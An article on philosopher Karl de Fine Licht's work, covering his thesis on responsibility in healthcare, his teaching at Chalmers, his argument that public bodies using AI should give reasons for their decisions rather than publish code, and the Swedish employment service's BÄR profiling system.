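# Karl de Fine Licht: philosopher of technology and public decision-making at Chalmers

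## Training, post at Chalmers, teaching and collaborators

Karl de Fine Licht is a Swedish philosopher at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg who works on the ethics of technology and of public decisions. Much of his recent writing is about AI, including how a state agency should use software that recommends decisions about citizens and what a university should do about students who write with ChatGPT. Readers in AI policy are most likely to know him for arguing in 2020, with the political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht, that public bodies using AI win acceptance more by explaining their decisions than by disclosing their code.

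He came to these questions from moral philosophy. He took his doctorate in practical philosophy (the Swedish name for ethics, political philosophy and related fields) at the University of Gothenburg, where he defended his thesis, *Responsibility and health*, on 12 February 2014. The thesis is under the name Karl Persson de Fine Licht, but he had published its four papers as Karl Persson, so searching only for his present name will miss them.

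### The thesis: responsibility and health

The thesis concerns moral responsibility and priorities in healthcare, not legitimacy, which is a main subject of his later work. Policymakers and researchers had proposed that publicly funded healthcare should give lower priority to conditions caused by smoking, overweight or extreme sports, arguing that these patients are responsible for their own illness. Persson doubted that they are. Philosophers have old and unrefuted arguments that nobody is responsible for anything, and even someone who rejects those arguments must account for everyday excuses such as addiction and blameless ignorance.

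He wrote the first two papers with Gunnar Björnsson, a philosopher then at Linköping and Gothenburg. In *The Explanatory Component of Moral Responsibility*, Björnsson and Persson (2012) first asked how people decide that someone is responsible, then whether people are responsible. Their explanation hypothesis is that to judge a person responsible for an event is to treat that person's motives as a significant part of what explains it. "Motives" here include values, priorities, habits and a lack of concern.

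The hypothesis has three conditions. First, motives of that type must commonly explain outcomes of that type. A man who likes plaid vests is not responsible for being stalked by someone obsessed with them, because a taste in clothes does not normally lead to stalking. Second, motives of that type must tend to respond to praise and blame, which is why phobias and compulsions count as excuses. Third, the motive must be part of a significant explanation in the case at hand. In a second paper, *A Unified Empirical Account of Responsibility Judgments* (2013), Björnsson and Persson added a fourth condition for moral responsibility in particular, which is that the motives must matter morally.

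The most important word is "significant". A smoke alarm goes off because there is smoke and because its battery works, but people cite the smoke as the explanation because they take the battery for granted. Björnsson and Persson apply the same point to a bank clerk who hands money to robbers. If the robbers threaten to dump rotten vegetables on the windshield of the clerk's car, anyone explaining the bank's loss would mention the clerk's priorities. But if they threaten to murder the clerk and several customers, almost anyone would hand over the money, so the clerk's motives no longer seem a significant part of the explanation and the clerk no longer seems responsible.

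The judgment can also change while the facts stay the same. Someone who takes the clerk's point of view treats the death threat as given and asks what to do about it. From that point of view, the clerk's motives determine the outcome, and the clerk may well feel responsible for both the lost money and the saved lives.

Björnsson and Persson use this to answer the sceptical arguments. The philosopher Galen Strawson argues that people are not responsible for the heredity and early experience that formed their characters, that any later effort to change themselves comes from the character they already have, and that chance cannot make anyone responsible either. So if responsibility for an act requires responsibility for the character behind it, nobody is responsible for anything. Björnsson and Persson grant that the argument is appealing. They say this is because the phrase "heredity and early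 experience" makes an enormously complex set of causes look like a simple explanation, next to which the person's motives seem to explain little. Everyday explanations stop sooner. If Sam arrives late because of a pile-up on the highway, "there was an accident" is enough, and nobody understands the lateness better for hearing that one of the drivers was on the phone.

Some experimental results fit this well. Persson cites a 2007 study by Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe in which 72 per cent of participants held a man named Bill responsible for killing his wife and children, even though factors outside his control had determined the act. When Nichols and Knobe asked the question in general terms, most people gave the opposite answer. They suspected that emotion made the difference, so these two results alone are not enough to establish the explanation hypothesis.

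One objection is that people may blame first and then pick an explanation to match. Björnsson and Persson reply that people generally pick out whatever surprises them as the explanation, so it can be predicted without asking about blame. This reply works better for the smoke alarm than for a receptionist who breaks the rules by letting burglars in, because the receptionist's action is surprising partly because of norms. The step from psychology to ethics is harder still. The hypothesis describes how people judge, and Björnsson and Persson need a further argument that the everyday perspective is the one to trust. They say that we have no good reason to adopt the sceptic's unusual frame and good reason not to. A sceptic can answer that the frame is unusual only because people seldom think about where their motives come from.

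In the third paper, *The right perspective on responsibility for ill health*, Persson (2013) concluded that policymakers should not see people as responsible for their lifestyle diseases, but healthcare staff should. These conclusions are consistent on his model because the two groups look at the same patient against different backgrounds, and each can choose the background that suits its job. He argued that policymakers who hold people responsible may lose the motivation to help them and to deal with the social causes of illness, which is bad on both utilitarian and egalitarian views. For clinical care, he gave more weight to autonomy and to patients taking part in decisions. He cited a Swedish study in which people on long-term sick leave felt more able to return to work when staff treated them with respect, and he presumed that staff show this respect more often when they regard patients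 as accountable.

A good deal depends on that presumption. Persson noted that many doctors hold negative attitudes towards obese patients, and a doctor told to see such patients as responsible might just as easily blame them. He also conceded that anyone who ranks autonomy above the other values can reject the advice to policymakers.

The fourth paper applies all this to one treatment, bariatric surgery, which makes people lose weight by altering the stomach or gut. It cost at least $14,500 per operation at the time, and its spread had set off a heated argument about money. In *Why Bariatric Surgery Should be Given High Priority*, Persson (2012) argued that the principles of greatest need, utility and personal responsibility each give the surgery high priority, so he did not have to choose between them. The responsibility argument depends on his claim that obese people are not responsible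 for being obese, so it will not persuade someone who rejects that claim and thinks responsibility should govern rationing. He wrote before effective weight-loss drugs came into wide use, and a ranking by utility would now have to compare surgery with them.

### From Gothenburg to Chalmers

In a biographical note to *Image-Based AI Tools for Design Engineering*, a 2024 paper with the Chalmers lecturer Andreas Dagman, de Fine Licht lists the positions he held after his defence: a postdoctoral post at KTH, the technical university in Stockholm; a permanent job as researcher and research manager at RISE, Sweden's state-owned research institute; a senior lectureship at Uppsala University; and a period as visiting scholar at the University of California, Berkeley. He gives no years for these, but dates his Chalmers post from 2019. He was still listed under RISE at a teaching conference on 9 January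 2019, so he probably moved later that year.

Two publications from 2019 link de Fine Licht's thesis to his later work. His Chalmers staff profile, *Karl de Fine Licht*, lists both under the journal *Bioethics*. He wrote them with a group that included Niels Nijsingh and Christian Munthe, a Gothenburg philosopher whose work on the goals of public health he had cited in the thesis. One deals with the social value of research on measures against antibiotic resistance, the growing ability of bacteria to survive the drugs meant to kill them. The other is a short text calling for a global health policy that is both feasible and justified. Resistance differs from obesity because one patient's use of a drug affects whether it works for everybody else. The question shifts from who brought an illness on themselves to what a public body may ask of a whole population, and de Fine Licht has stayed close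 to that second question since.

He now works in the division of Science, Technology and Society, within the department of Technology Management and Economics. His Swedish title at Chalmers is *universitetslektor*. The university's English pages list him sometimes as senior lecturer and sometimes as associate professor, apparently two translations of the same title.

He also has a role in CHAIR, the Chalmers AI Research Centre, which runs workshops and events and supports joint projects in basic AI research, AI for science and industrial applications. The Chalmers Foundation committed 317 million kronor (about 31 million euros) to it for 2019 to 2028, according to *A new Chalmers centre for artificial intelligence* (2018), by one of the centre's founders. One of the centre's co-directors is responsible for the ethical, legal and societal side of AI, and Chalmers' *AI Ethics and societal impact*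 lists de Fine Licht next to that role. That co-director organises seminars and courses, advises researchers and helps assess applications for the centre's funding.

The last of these duties gives the job some authority, because CHAIR has had a written ethical policy since May 2019 and tells applicants to address ethics in their proposals. Under the policy, nobody should build or spread an AI system unless its benefits clearly outweigh its risk of harm, counting the effects on third parties and the environment as well as on the system's owners and users. The policy doesn't explain how to weigh these benefits and risks. De Fine Licht later worked on that problem with Anna Folland, a philosopher who studies the concept of harm.

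### Teaching ethics to engineers

Part of his teaching is in Tracks, a set of elective courses outside Chalmers' ordinary degree programmes. The university launched Tracks in February 2019 with money from the Chalmers Foundation. The courses are open to alumni and to students in their second to fifth year, and according to Chalmers' *Tracks*, they are meant to get people from different disciplines working on the same problem. In spring 2025 de Fine Licht taught one of the courses with Helene Ahlborg. Chalmers' *Technology, politics, society* describes a class of at most 15, shared with the University of Gothenburg, on subjects such as autonomous weapons, data mining by technology companies and geoengineering. The students write short essays and do a project in mixed teams.

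Before de Fine Licht worked at Chalmers, he helped Jonas Sjöblom build an ethics exercise for Sjöblom's master's course there on internal combustion engines. Students began using it in autumn 2017. The background was "dieselgate", the discovery in 2015 that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. *Ethics in Automotive Engineering* (Sjöblom and de Fine Licht 2019) describes one of the cases, in which Martin, an engineer, must decide whether to accept a software update that Volkswagen offers for his diesel Passat. Volkswagen promises that the car will perform as well as before. Martin remembers from his own course on engines that emissions of nitrogen oxides rise with thermal efficiency, so he suspects that the promise is not quite true. He drives an hour each way to work, he spends a lot on fuel, and no authority will check whether he has had the update.

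Students answer in pairs, on one page, following what Sjöblom calls de Fine Licht's "recipe", a general model for critical thinking about ethical issues. They begin with the case and work upwards, instead of first learning ethical theories and then applying them. One student reported a change of mind after doing the analysis, while another saw no reason for the exercise to be in the programme. The course evaluation averaged 3.91 in 2017 and 3.85 in 2018, which Sjöblom and de Fine Licht call generally positive but not excellent. Everybody passed, and they admit that the marking was not very rigorous. Many students looked for the one "golden" answer even though the task asked for a reasoned yes or no. Nobody tested whether the students reasoned better about such cases than they did before.

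He and Ulrika Lundqvist, a colleague at Chalmers, have argued more generally that ethics needs to be taught as part of education for sustainable development. Their chapter appeared in a Routledge handbook of sustainability education in 2025.

In his study with Dagman, de Fine Licht moved from teaching ethics to observing how students used a new technology. The two ran a workshop for two groups of 35 to 40 students each, in the first and second year of Chalmers' programme in industrial design engineering. About half had used a language model such as ChatGPT, but only around a fifth had tried programs that generate images from text, such as DALL-E and Midjourney. After an introduction to writing prompts, the students experimented with the image tools. They then answered four open questions, alone or in small groups, about their experience, their creative process, collaboration with AI and the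 ethical issues that mattered most to them. Dagman and de Fine Licht sorted the answers into themes and added their own observations.

Students liked being able to get a detailed picture of an idea in moments, without long training in sketching, but they struggled to get the picture they had in mind. The word "innovative" produced futuristic versions of things that already exist, and "environment" produced green colours and leaves. Students also worried about losing their own skills, who owns a generated image, and jobs. One first-year student compared the human to a driver and the AI to the car, but qualified the comparison with "So far...".

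Dagman and de Fine Licht were more surprised by the students' reluctance. In a year of discussions with colleagues, they had found that many teachers saw students as eager users who needed holding back. These design students seemed sceptical and anxious, and most had not used the tools relevant to their future trade. Dagman and de Fine Licht concluded that avoiding the tools could hurt the students after graduation. They recommended teaching skills that will outlast any one tool, such as describing materials and moods precisely and documenting in a thesis how they used AI.

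The evidence for the reluctance is weak. Cost or unfamiliarity, rather than avoidance, could explain why few students had tried image generators. One question was explicitly about ethics, so it is unsurprising that students raised ethical concerns. The paper doesn't report how many students held each view. The usage figures date from the first year or so after ChatGPT's release and don't show what students do in 2026. The workshop was still worth running as a check on what teachers assumed about their students at the time.

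### Work outside AI

About two-thirds of the publications on his Chalmers profile concern subjects other than AI. Since 2017 he has written on hostile architecture, meaning benches, spikes and other fittings that keep unwanted people out of public places, and in 2025 he and Stefan Molnar published a study of whose uses of public space count in Gothenburg. With Folland he has tried to work out what "social sustainability" means, a phrase that planners often use but seldom define. In 2021 he and the philosopher Bengt Brülde proposed new definitions of trust and reliance, after setting out what a good definition of either must achieve. His work on solar power, mostly with Maria Håkansson, concerns justice in the siting of large solar parks, including procedural justice, which is fairness in how a decision is made rather than in its outcome. Chalmers lists a further project, running from 2026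 to 2029, on where to put solar and wind power. In these papers, as in his work on AI, he takes a term that officials already use, asks what it should mean, and then uses the clarified term to examine a public decision. In 2025 he applied procedural justice to both solar parks and public AI.

### Jenny de Fine Licht and the two kinds of legitimacy

His most important co-author on AI in government is Jenny de Fine Licht, a political scientist at the University of Gothenburg. Before he took up the subject, she had studied how transparency in decision-making affects the public's perceptions of legitimacy in her doctoral thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandora's Box?* (2014). He contributed a philosopher's concern with definitions and a long interest, dating from his own thesis, in what people accept as an explanation. He worked with two other Gothenburg researchers, the computational linguist Alexander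 Berman and Vanja Carlsson, who studies public administration, on a 2024 study of software at the Swedish employment service.

"Legitimacy" has two senses that are easy to confuse. Perceived legitimacy is the degree to which people regard a decision, or whoever made it, as worthy of acceptance. Researchers can measure it with surveys and experiments. Justified legitimacy, which philosophers usually call normative, is whether the decision really is worthy of acceptance. A survey can't settle that question, which requires an argument about law, rights and fair procedure. A decision can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. An agency may lawfully refuse someone a benefit after a careful hearing and still meet general distrust. Another may refuse a benefit unlawfully, yet satisfy the applicant with a smooth, friendly explanation.

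## Why he favours explanations over open code

In 2020 Karl and Jenny de Fine Licht published a paper in *AI & Society* on how public bodies that use AI can win acceptance for their decisions. Many writers had demanded that governments open the "black box" of AI, usually so that outsiders could check it for errors and bias. The de Fine Lichts asked how this openness would affect perceived legitimacy. They concluded that an agency should explain its decisions and say who is accountable for them, and that making the whole process public could even reduce acceptance. They cared about acceptance because a state without it has to rely on coercion, which they call costly, inefficient and morally problematic.

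### What an agency can be open about

The de Fine Lichts define an organisation as becoming more transparent when it makes its workings or performance more available to someone else, by whatever means. A government does this if it publishes the source code of a program that predicts reoffending, so that the public can check its use in parole hearings. But code is only one of the things it could disclose. It could announce just the decision. Transparency in rationale means giving the reasons for the decision and naming who is accountable. Transparency in process means also publishing how the decision was reached, including deliberations, data and code. The de Fine Lichts treat these as matters of degree, since an agency can hardly give its reasons without revealing the decision, or show the whole process without revealing the reasons.

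They illustrate the difference with a sketch from the British comedy show *Little Britain*, in which an official types in a claimant's details and announces, "Computer says no." The joke works because people expect an official to give them a reason they could accept, even for a refusal. If the official instead showed the claimant a decision forest, a model that combines the results of many branching sets of rules, the claimant could see the whole calculation but still not understand the decision. The de Fine Lichts think this would make the scene even more absurd.

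They divide an AI-supported decision into three phases. In goal-setting, decision-makers choose the system's aims, how to weigh them when they conflict, and which data it may use. In coding, programmers build, train and test the system. In implementation, the agency uses the results, most plausibly as decision support, with an official formally making the decision. One of their examples is a system that chooses which buildings to renovate first. The criteria might include when each building was last renovated and how cost-effective its renovation would be, and these can lead to different choices. Setting their weights is often a highly political choice, even though the weights are written into the program as numbers.

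For the renovation system, the three kinds of transparency would reveal roughly the following:

| Phase | Decision only | Process | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting | The aims and their weights | The meetings where decision-makers argued about the weights | Why the date of the last renovation counts for more than cost, and who decided so |
| Coding | Which system the agency approved | Programmers' discussions, training data and test data | Why the agency accepts this data and this error rate |
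| Implementation | Which buildings come first | Source code and records of how officials use the results | Why one building ranks below another, and where to appeal |

A government could therefore publish all its code without explaining why it chose those weights. The phases also overlap. Officials may discover only once a system is in use that it discriminates, and then have to revisit the data or the goals.

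### Four arguments for full openness

Full transparency means disclosing both the process and the reasons in all three phases. The de Fine Lichts thought that its supporters had not yet made the best case for it, so they put together four arguments before answering them. The arguments correspond to four mechanisms that Jenny de Fine Licht had set out in her thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandora's Box?*

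One argument for open code is that people behave better when the public is watching. The de Fine Lichts reply that code simple enough for the public to understand would be easier to game, and that companies would have less incentive to innovate. In public meetings, people would also find it harder to change their minds, to dissent or to ask a question that might sound stupid, and a technology this complicated calls for many such questions. Decisions might also take longer, and a badly adjusted system can do a lot of damage quickly. The point about meetings is more convincing than the point about code. Ordinary citizens don't have to read the code if a journalist or a university department can read it for them, and programmers may take more care if they know somebody could look.

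De Fine Licht also disputes supporters' expectation that more information will bring more understanding, because it can lead to information overload. Someone who receives every deliberation, dataset and line of code has to search for the few facts that matter, and most people will realise this and not try.

The argument from control is that people feel more confident in representatives they can watch and, if necessary, replace. But people who already suspect that real politics happens in secret may think that the published code isn't the code in use, or that it has a back door. Others may look at the code, understand nothing and feel they have less control than they thought. In a footnote, the de Fine Lichts compare this second group with obese patients who try to lose weight with conventional help. Most of these patients fail and then feel less in control than before, because they had assumed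 they would succeed if they tried hard enough. The comparison draws on Karl de Fine Licht's earlier work on obesity, but the de Fine Lichts offer no evidence that it applies to source code.

Finally, people may regard an open procedure as fair even if they never look at it. The de Fine Lichts answer that openness can also disappoint people by showing them how authorities really make decisions, which is often by muddling through. Better procedures would help, but the de Fine Lichts doubt that any political process could fully satisfy the public, because conflict and inefficiency are part of politics.

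### The case for giving reasons

Their example of a good explanation comes from a bank, where an AI assistant helps a clerk judge a loan application. In a version with invented numbers, a loan of 200,000 kronor requires collateral worth 50,000, because 12 per cent of earlier borrowers with less than that defaulted. The customer has 49,900, so the bank refuses the loan. From the explanation, she learns the rule, the reason for it and how far short she falls. If she thinks the refusal is unfair, she can put her case to the clerk, who starts an appeal.

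She would have a good case. The 12 per cent covers everyone below the line, including people with no collateral at all, and someone 100 kronor short is probably about as safe as someone just above it. To prove this, she would need the default rate among borrowers close to the line, which the explanation doesn't give. So a short explanation can be enough to start an appeal but not to win it, and someone involved in the appeal needs access to the data.

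The de Fine Lichts argue that giving reasons can bring all four benefits people hope to get from full openness. Officials who know they must justify a decision are likely to weigh it more carefully, and they can still speak freely in the meeting beforehand. People understand a short explanation more easily than an archive. They also learn whom to hold accountable, and can react when something is obviously wrong without constantly monitoring the agency. An agency that gives reasons also signals respect, which may help people accept a decision that goes against them.

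This works best when the rule is simple, as in the loan case. A system that weighs hundreds of features may have no single threshold, and any one-sentence explanation of its output will leave things out.

### Are the published reasons the real ones?

The de Fine Lichts raise the objection of window-dressing against their own proposal. Decision-makers may decide for one reason and afterwards construct a better-looking one for the public. An outsider could detect this only by examining the decision process, which their proposal keeps closed.

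The de Fine Lichts answer with a 2007 study of lobbyists in the European Union by the political scientist Daniel Naurin. He found that even lobbyists, the people one would most expect to behave differently behind closed doors, had to present serious, well-reasoned arguments in private, or in his phrase to "get dressed for politics". They infer that public and private conduct differ less than people tend to believe, and that having to give reasons has a good chance of keeping officials mindful of whom they serve.

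The reply has limits. Lobbyists need to persuade someone in the room, but an agency that has already decided may not. A respectable argument made in private may also not be the one that determined the decision. Naurin studied people, so his findings apply more to goal-setting and coding than to implementation, where software may generate the explanation. Such an explanation can misdescribe the calculation even if nobody intends to deceive.

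Giving experts access to the system is a better safeguard, and the de Fine Lichts allow it. Their limits on access apply to the general public, not to auditors, researchers and others who can decipher algorithms. An auditor could compare the published reasons with the process and report any mismatch. The de Fine Lichts don't work out who should appoint the auditors or what the public should learn from them, although much of the protection against window-dressing depends on this.

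They also admit that their analysis "builds on a considerable number of assumptions and guesses", and call for experiments on how people react to explanations from humans and from AI.

### What experiments have found

They could draw on Jenny de Fine Licht's earlier experiments, which were not about AI. She and three colleagues gave people short invented scenarios about representatives making decisions in schools, and varied how open the procedure was. In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (2011), De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues found that people accepted the procedure more readily when they had some insight into the reasoning, and that careful reasons given after a closed meeting could provide that insight. Full openness did better only when it revealed a discussion close to the democratic ideal of respectful, rational argument. When the study appeared in *Governance* in 2014,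 De Fine Licht and colleagues still described transparency reforms as rather unpredictable. The 2020 paper largely extends the study's result to AI.

In another experiment, with 1,099 participants, Jenny de Fine Licht found that people who perceived a decision process as transparent also thought it fairer and were more willing to accept the outcome (*Transparency actually*, 2014). But their perceptions depended largely on cues, such as statements from outside sources, and actual transparency had no direct effect on acceptance. If the same is true of AI, an agency gains little public acceptance by opening its code and might gain more by having outsiders praise its openness.

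The effect of transparency also depends on what is being decided. Across the five experiments in Jenny de Fine Licht's thesis, justifications alone could do as well as more demanding kinds of transparency or better, but transparency could lower perceived legitimacy in matters of life and death. In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), one of the thesis's five papers, she argued that transparency is less effective when a policy trades off human life or well-being. An agency should therefore be careful about applying the 2020 advice to a system that ranks patients for treatment.

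Later researchers tested the idea on algorithms. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, used two scenarios: a refused visa, where the official has little discretion, and suspected welfare fraud, where the official has more. Explaining the algorithm affected trust more than making it accessible did, and part of the effect extended to the human decision-maker. This fits the de Fine Lichts' view, though the effects were not robust across the two scenarios. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, repeated the study in China. Explanations again increased trust, but so did accessibility, so the preference for explanations over open code may depend on the country.

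The Dutch police use an algorithmic system that gives citizens recommendations. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) used a mock version of it in two representative experiments. The first, with 717 people, compared an explanation of the procedure, an explanation of the rationale and a combination of the two. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 people, added specific instructions for getting the desired result. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may respond to the effort of explaining, whatever the explanation contains. The study doesn't support full transparency, since describing a procedure discloses much less than publishing code. But it also provides no evidence that giving reasons works better than describing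 the process.

The most detailed figures come from a preregistered experiment in Germany with 4,250 people, reported in Henning and Langenbach's *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024; Erasmus University Rotterdam lists a 2026 journal version). The experiment used three cases: an asylum seeker who wants to move closer to his sister, a mother who wants a daycare place and a student who applies for a master's programme. Each participant read official letters that came either from a human or from a fully automated system, and rated the fairness of the outcome and of the procedure from 1 to 7.

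In the daycare case, all the letters refused the mother a place. One gave no reason, and another said only that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations". A third stated the general rule, that places depend on capacity at the chosen centres. The last two added something about her own case, either that those centres were full (a causal explanation) or that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away (a counterfactual one). Across all three cases, fairness ratings rose by these amounts compared with a letter that gave no reason:

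| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Counterfactual explanation | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Causal explanation | +0.82 | +1.22 |

When people were given no reasons, they rated automated decisions about 0.58 points below human ones. A causal explanation shrank the gap to 0.17. This is good evidence that reasons about the individual case matter, and that they matter most when the decision is automated. It doesn't show that reasons work better than openness, because nobody in the experiment saw any code or deliberations.

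The "applicable regulations" letter gives reason to worry about window-dressing, because it suggests that an agency that only wanted approval could get some with very little effort. The letter explains nothing, yet it produced about a quarter of the gain from a causal explanation when the decision was automated, and nearly half when a human decided. In the university case, when a human decided, people rated it no less fair than the letters that gave individual reasons.

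### Does acceptance justify a decision?

Two experiments on courts make the same worry more serious. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants to evaluate decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, or a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Adding the reviewer removed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. Public agencies that use decision-support systems run the same risk, since an official can approve a recommendation after barely reading it.

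The de Fine Lichts recommend explanations if the goal is perceived legitimacy. They don't claim that winning acceptance justifies a policy, and they leave it to further research to determine which reasons a democratic state may properly give.

Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari discussed justified legitimacy in the same journal in 2022. Following the philosopher Thomas Christiano, they hold that people have an interest in being treated as equals and in being able to see that they are. An authority's decisions must therefore serve the aims of the democratic lawmaker, rest on reasons that connect those aims to the case at hand, and make those reasons accessible. A judge who convicts by tossing a coin acts wrongly even if the defendant is guilty. On this view, a made-up reason does not make a decision legitimate, no matter how many people accept it.

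They agree with the de Fine Lichts that citizens need reasons more than complete openness, but they set a stricter standard for what counts as a reason. The police may fine a motorist for driving at a measured speed over the limit, but not for driving a sports car, even if sports cars are statistically associated with speeding. Machine learning typically works in the second way, sorting people by their similarity to others. If the lender in the loan example were a state agency, the customer could complain that it had refused her because of what other borrowers did.

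The agency could reply that laws often draw lines on statistical grounds, as speed limits do. Once a public rule requires 50,000 kronor in collateral, the reason for the refusal is a fact about her, that she has less. This is a fair answer if the lawmaker, or an agency acting for the lawmaker, chose the line and defended it openly, but it is much weaker if the line came from a model's analysis of old data and nobody can explain why it is there.

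Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari would allow the state to use machine learning, even opaque systems, within institutions that are themselves public and give reasons. The authority must openly justify its decision to introduce the system, and the bodies that hear appeals must not use machine learning themselves. The customer who is 100 kronor short would then be entitled to have a person reconsider her case, without running it through another model.

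## Conflicts between values in public AI

Since 2020, Swedish jobseekers have faced a real system comparable to the one in the invented loan example. That year the Swedish Public Employment Service launched Prepare and Match (*Rusta och matcha*), in which jobseekers get training or guidance from a provider they choose. The agency uses a decision-support system, BÄR, to sort people into three groups: those too close to the job market to need the programme, those suitable for it, and those so far from the job market that they need more intensive help. Caseworkers formally make the decision, but the agency tells them to follow the system's recommendation in most cases.

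De Fine Licht has written about BÄR twice, with Berman and Carlsson in 2024 and alone in 2025. In the 2025 work, he used BÄR to try out a general method for handling conflicts between values.

### How BÄR sorts jobseekers

*Too Far Away from the Job Market* (Berman, 2024) gives the fullest description of BÄR, based on public documents and two years of emails with the agency. BÄR uses a neural network, a model whose internal calculations are too complex for people to follow. The agency trained it on 1.1 million snapshots of jobseekers from a ten-year period. The network uses details such as age, education, earlier unemployment and the income level of the person's postal area to estimate their chance of having a job within six months. A simpler rule then assigns the person to a group based on this estimate and how long they have been unemployed.

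The agency sometimes adjusts the boundaries between the groups, partly to keep enrolment within its budget. A jobseeker can become "too far away from the job market" because the agency moved a threshold. The agency does not mention this in its decision letters or on its website.

A typical letter names four factors, such as "your city of residence", without explaining how each affected the decision. The length of unemployment always comes first, whether or not it mattered most. The agency ranks the other factors with LIME, a method that approximates the neural network around one case with a simpler model and uses that model to estimate each factor's importance. The approximation can be wrong, and LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction. Berman imagines a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has an estimated 40 per cent chance of a job. BÄR classes this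 person as too near to the job market because the unemployment is so short. The explanation may still list age as a contributing factor, although age lowered the estimated chance and so counted against that classification. People the agency turns down get a written explanation only if they ask for one.

Caseworkers see a similar list of ten factors, and the agency tells them not to edit the automatic text. They must contact a special working group to overrule a refusal, but the group rarely makes exceptions, and some caseworkers are reluctant to try. De Fine Licht prefers published reasons to open code, but this doesn't help the agency, since the reasons in its letters may not be the ones that determined the decision.

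In *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024) assessed BÄR against conditions for trustworthy AI that included interpretability, accountability and fairness. They explained the gap between the agency's ambitions and its practice using three theories of organisations, which concern the outside expectations an organisation answers to, the staff and knowledge it can draw on, and the balance between using what it has and trying something new. They traced the problems to the agency's managers as well as to the neural network, because the managers lacked a good technical understanding of the system and pressure to save money often came before ethics. They recommended involving jobseekers in decisions, teaching managers and staff more about AI, and making better use of the agency's skilled people.

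There is good evidence about the letters' wording but weaker evidence about their effects. Berman analysed the text and compared it with how the system works, but he didn't ask jobseekers what they understood, and he recommends that someone do so.

The agency introduced a second version of the programme in April 2023 and set out further changes for 2026 in *Ökad kostnadseffektivitet i matchningstjänsterna*, a report on cost-effectiveness. In November 2026 IMY, the Swedish privacy authority, opened an inspection of the AI tool that assesses jobseekers for the programme. According to Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026), IMY will examine whether the profiling breaks the law and whether the agency told jobseekers about it. Wallenrud (2026) reports in *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas* that the inspection follows warnings about poor transparency and automated decisions.

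### Derivative and fundamental values

In *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance*, de Fine Licht (2025) argues that an agency often can't meet all the conditions for trustworthy AI at once, and so needs a justifiable way of choosing between them.

He begins by asking whether a conflict is real. An agency should define its terms precisely, because "accuracy" and "transparency" may conflict under one definition but not another. It should then ask why each value matters. A derivative value matters because it serves a more basic one. An explanation, for instance, helps an official legally justify a decision and a citizen appeal it. If a less detailed explanation serves both purposes as well, the agency loses nothing important by choosing it.

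A fundamental value can't be reduced to a more basic one in this way. For a Swedish agency, de Fine Licht takes most fundamental values from the official statement of the state's core values: democracy, legality, objectivity, free formation of opinion, respect, and efficiency and service. He adds the government's instruction to the employment service to prioritize people furthest from the job market. Some conditions of trustworthy AI, such as the duty to justify high-stakes decisions publicly, are also fundamental.

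When derivative values conflict, an agency can look to the values they serve, but there may be nothing further to look to when the conflict is between fundamental values. Philosophers call two options incommensurable if it is not determinately true that one is better than, worse than, or as good as the other. Two options can fail to be equally good even if neither is better. Suppose an agency can't decide between a more accurate system and a more explainable one. If they were exactly equal, raising the first system's accuracy by a tenth of a point would settle the matter, but such a small improvement usually doesn't.

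### Three rules for eliminating options

Before anyone deliberates, de Fine Licht wants the agency to discard the systems it has no good reason to choose. He borrows three rules for doing this from decision theory and the philosophy of value. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

The dominance principle removes a system if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. If one system is right about 70 per cent of jobseekers and caseworkers can explain 60 per cent of its recommendations, the principle removes a rival that is right about 65 per cent and equally explainable. The rival would remain if caseworkers could explain 61 per cent of its recommendations, so the rule is safe but removes few systems.

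Supervaluationism handles vague words by ruling out any system that does worse than another under every reasonable definition. Suppose "transparency" covers both how well caseworkers understand a system and how well jobseekers do. System X scores 90 with caseworkers and 50 with jobseekers, while system Y scores 50 and 70. Dominance can't rank them because each scores higher with one group. If every reasonable definition gives caseworkers between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight, X scores between 66 and 74 and Y between 58 and 62, so X is more transparent whichever definition the agency chooses. But if someone could reasonably give jobseekers 80 per cent of the weight, Y would score 66 and X 58 under that definition, and the rule would remove neither. The result can therefore depend on who decides which definitions are reasonable.

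The third rule is the economist Amartya Sen's maximality. A rational choice doesn't have to be the best option, only one to which no other option is better. Take three systems:

| System | Accuracy | Recommendations caseworkers can explain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% |
| B | 70% | 60% |
| C | 65% | 50% |

The agency can rule out C because it is worse than B on both counts, even though nobody can rank C against A. A and B both remain, and the agency may choose either without proving that it is the best. De Fine Licht presents maximality as a further filter, but it relies on the other two rules to establish that one system is worse than another. Its main contribution is to let an agency choose rationally without a complete ranking.

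### Why deliberate and then vote?

An agency left with A and B could toss a coin. De Fine Licht follows the philosophers Anders Herlitz and Karim Sadek in rejecting this for important decisions, because the people affected have real reasons for disagreeing and a coin toss gives them no reason for the choice. He also cites Chrisoula Andreou's point that random choices can go wrong over time. In the table, an agency that has B may switch to A, since neither is better, and later from A to C for the same reason. Each step seems permissible, but the agency ends up with C, which is worse than B.

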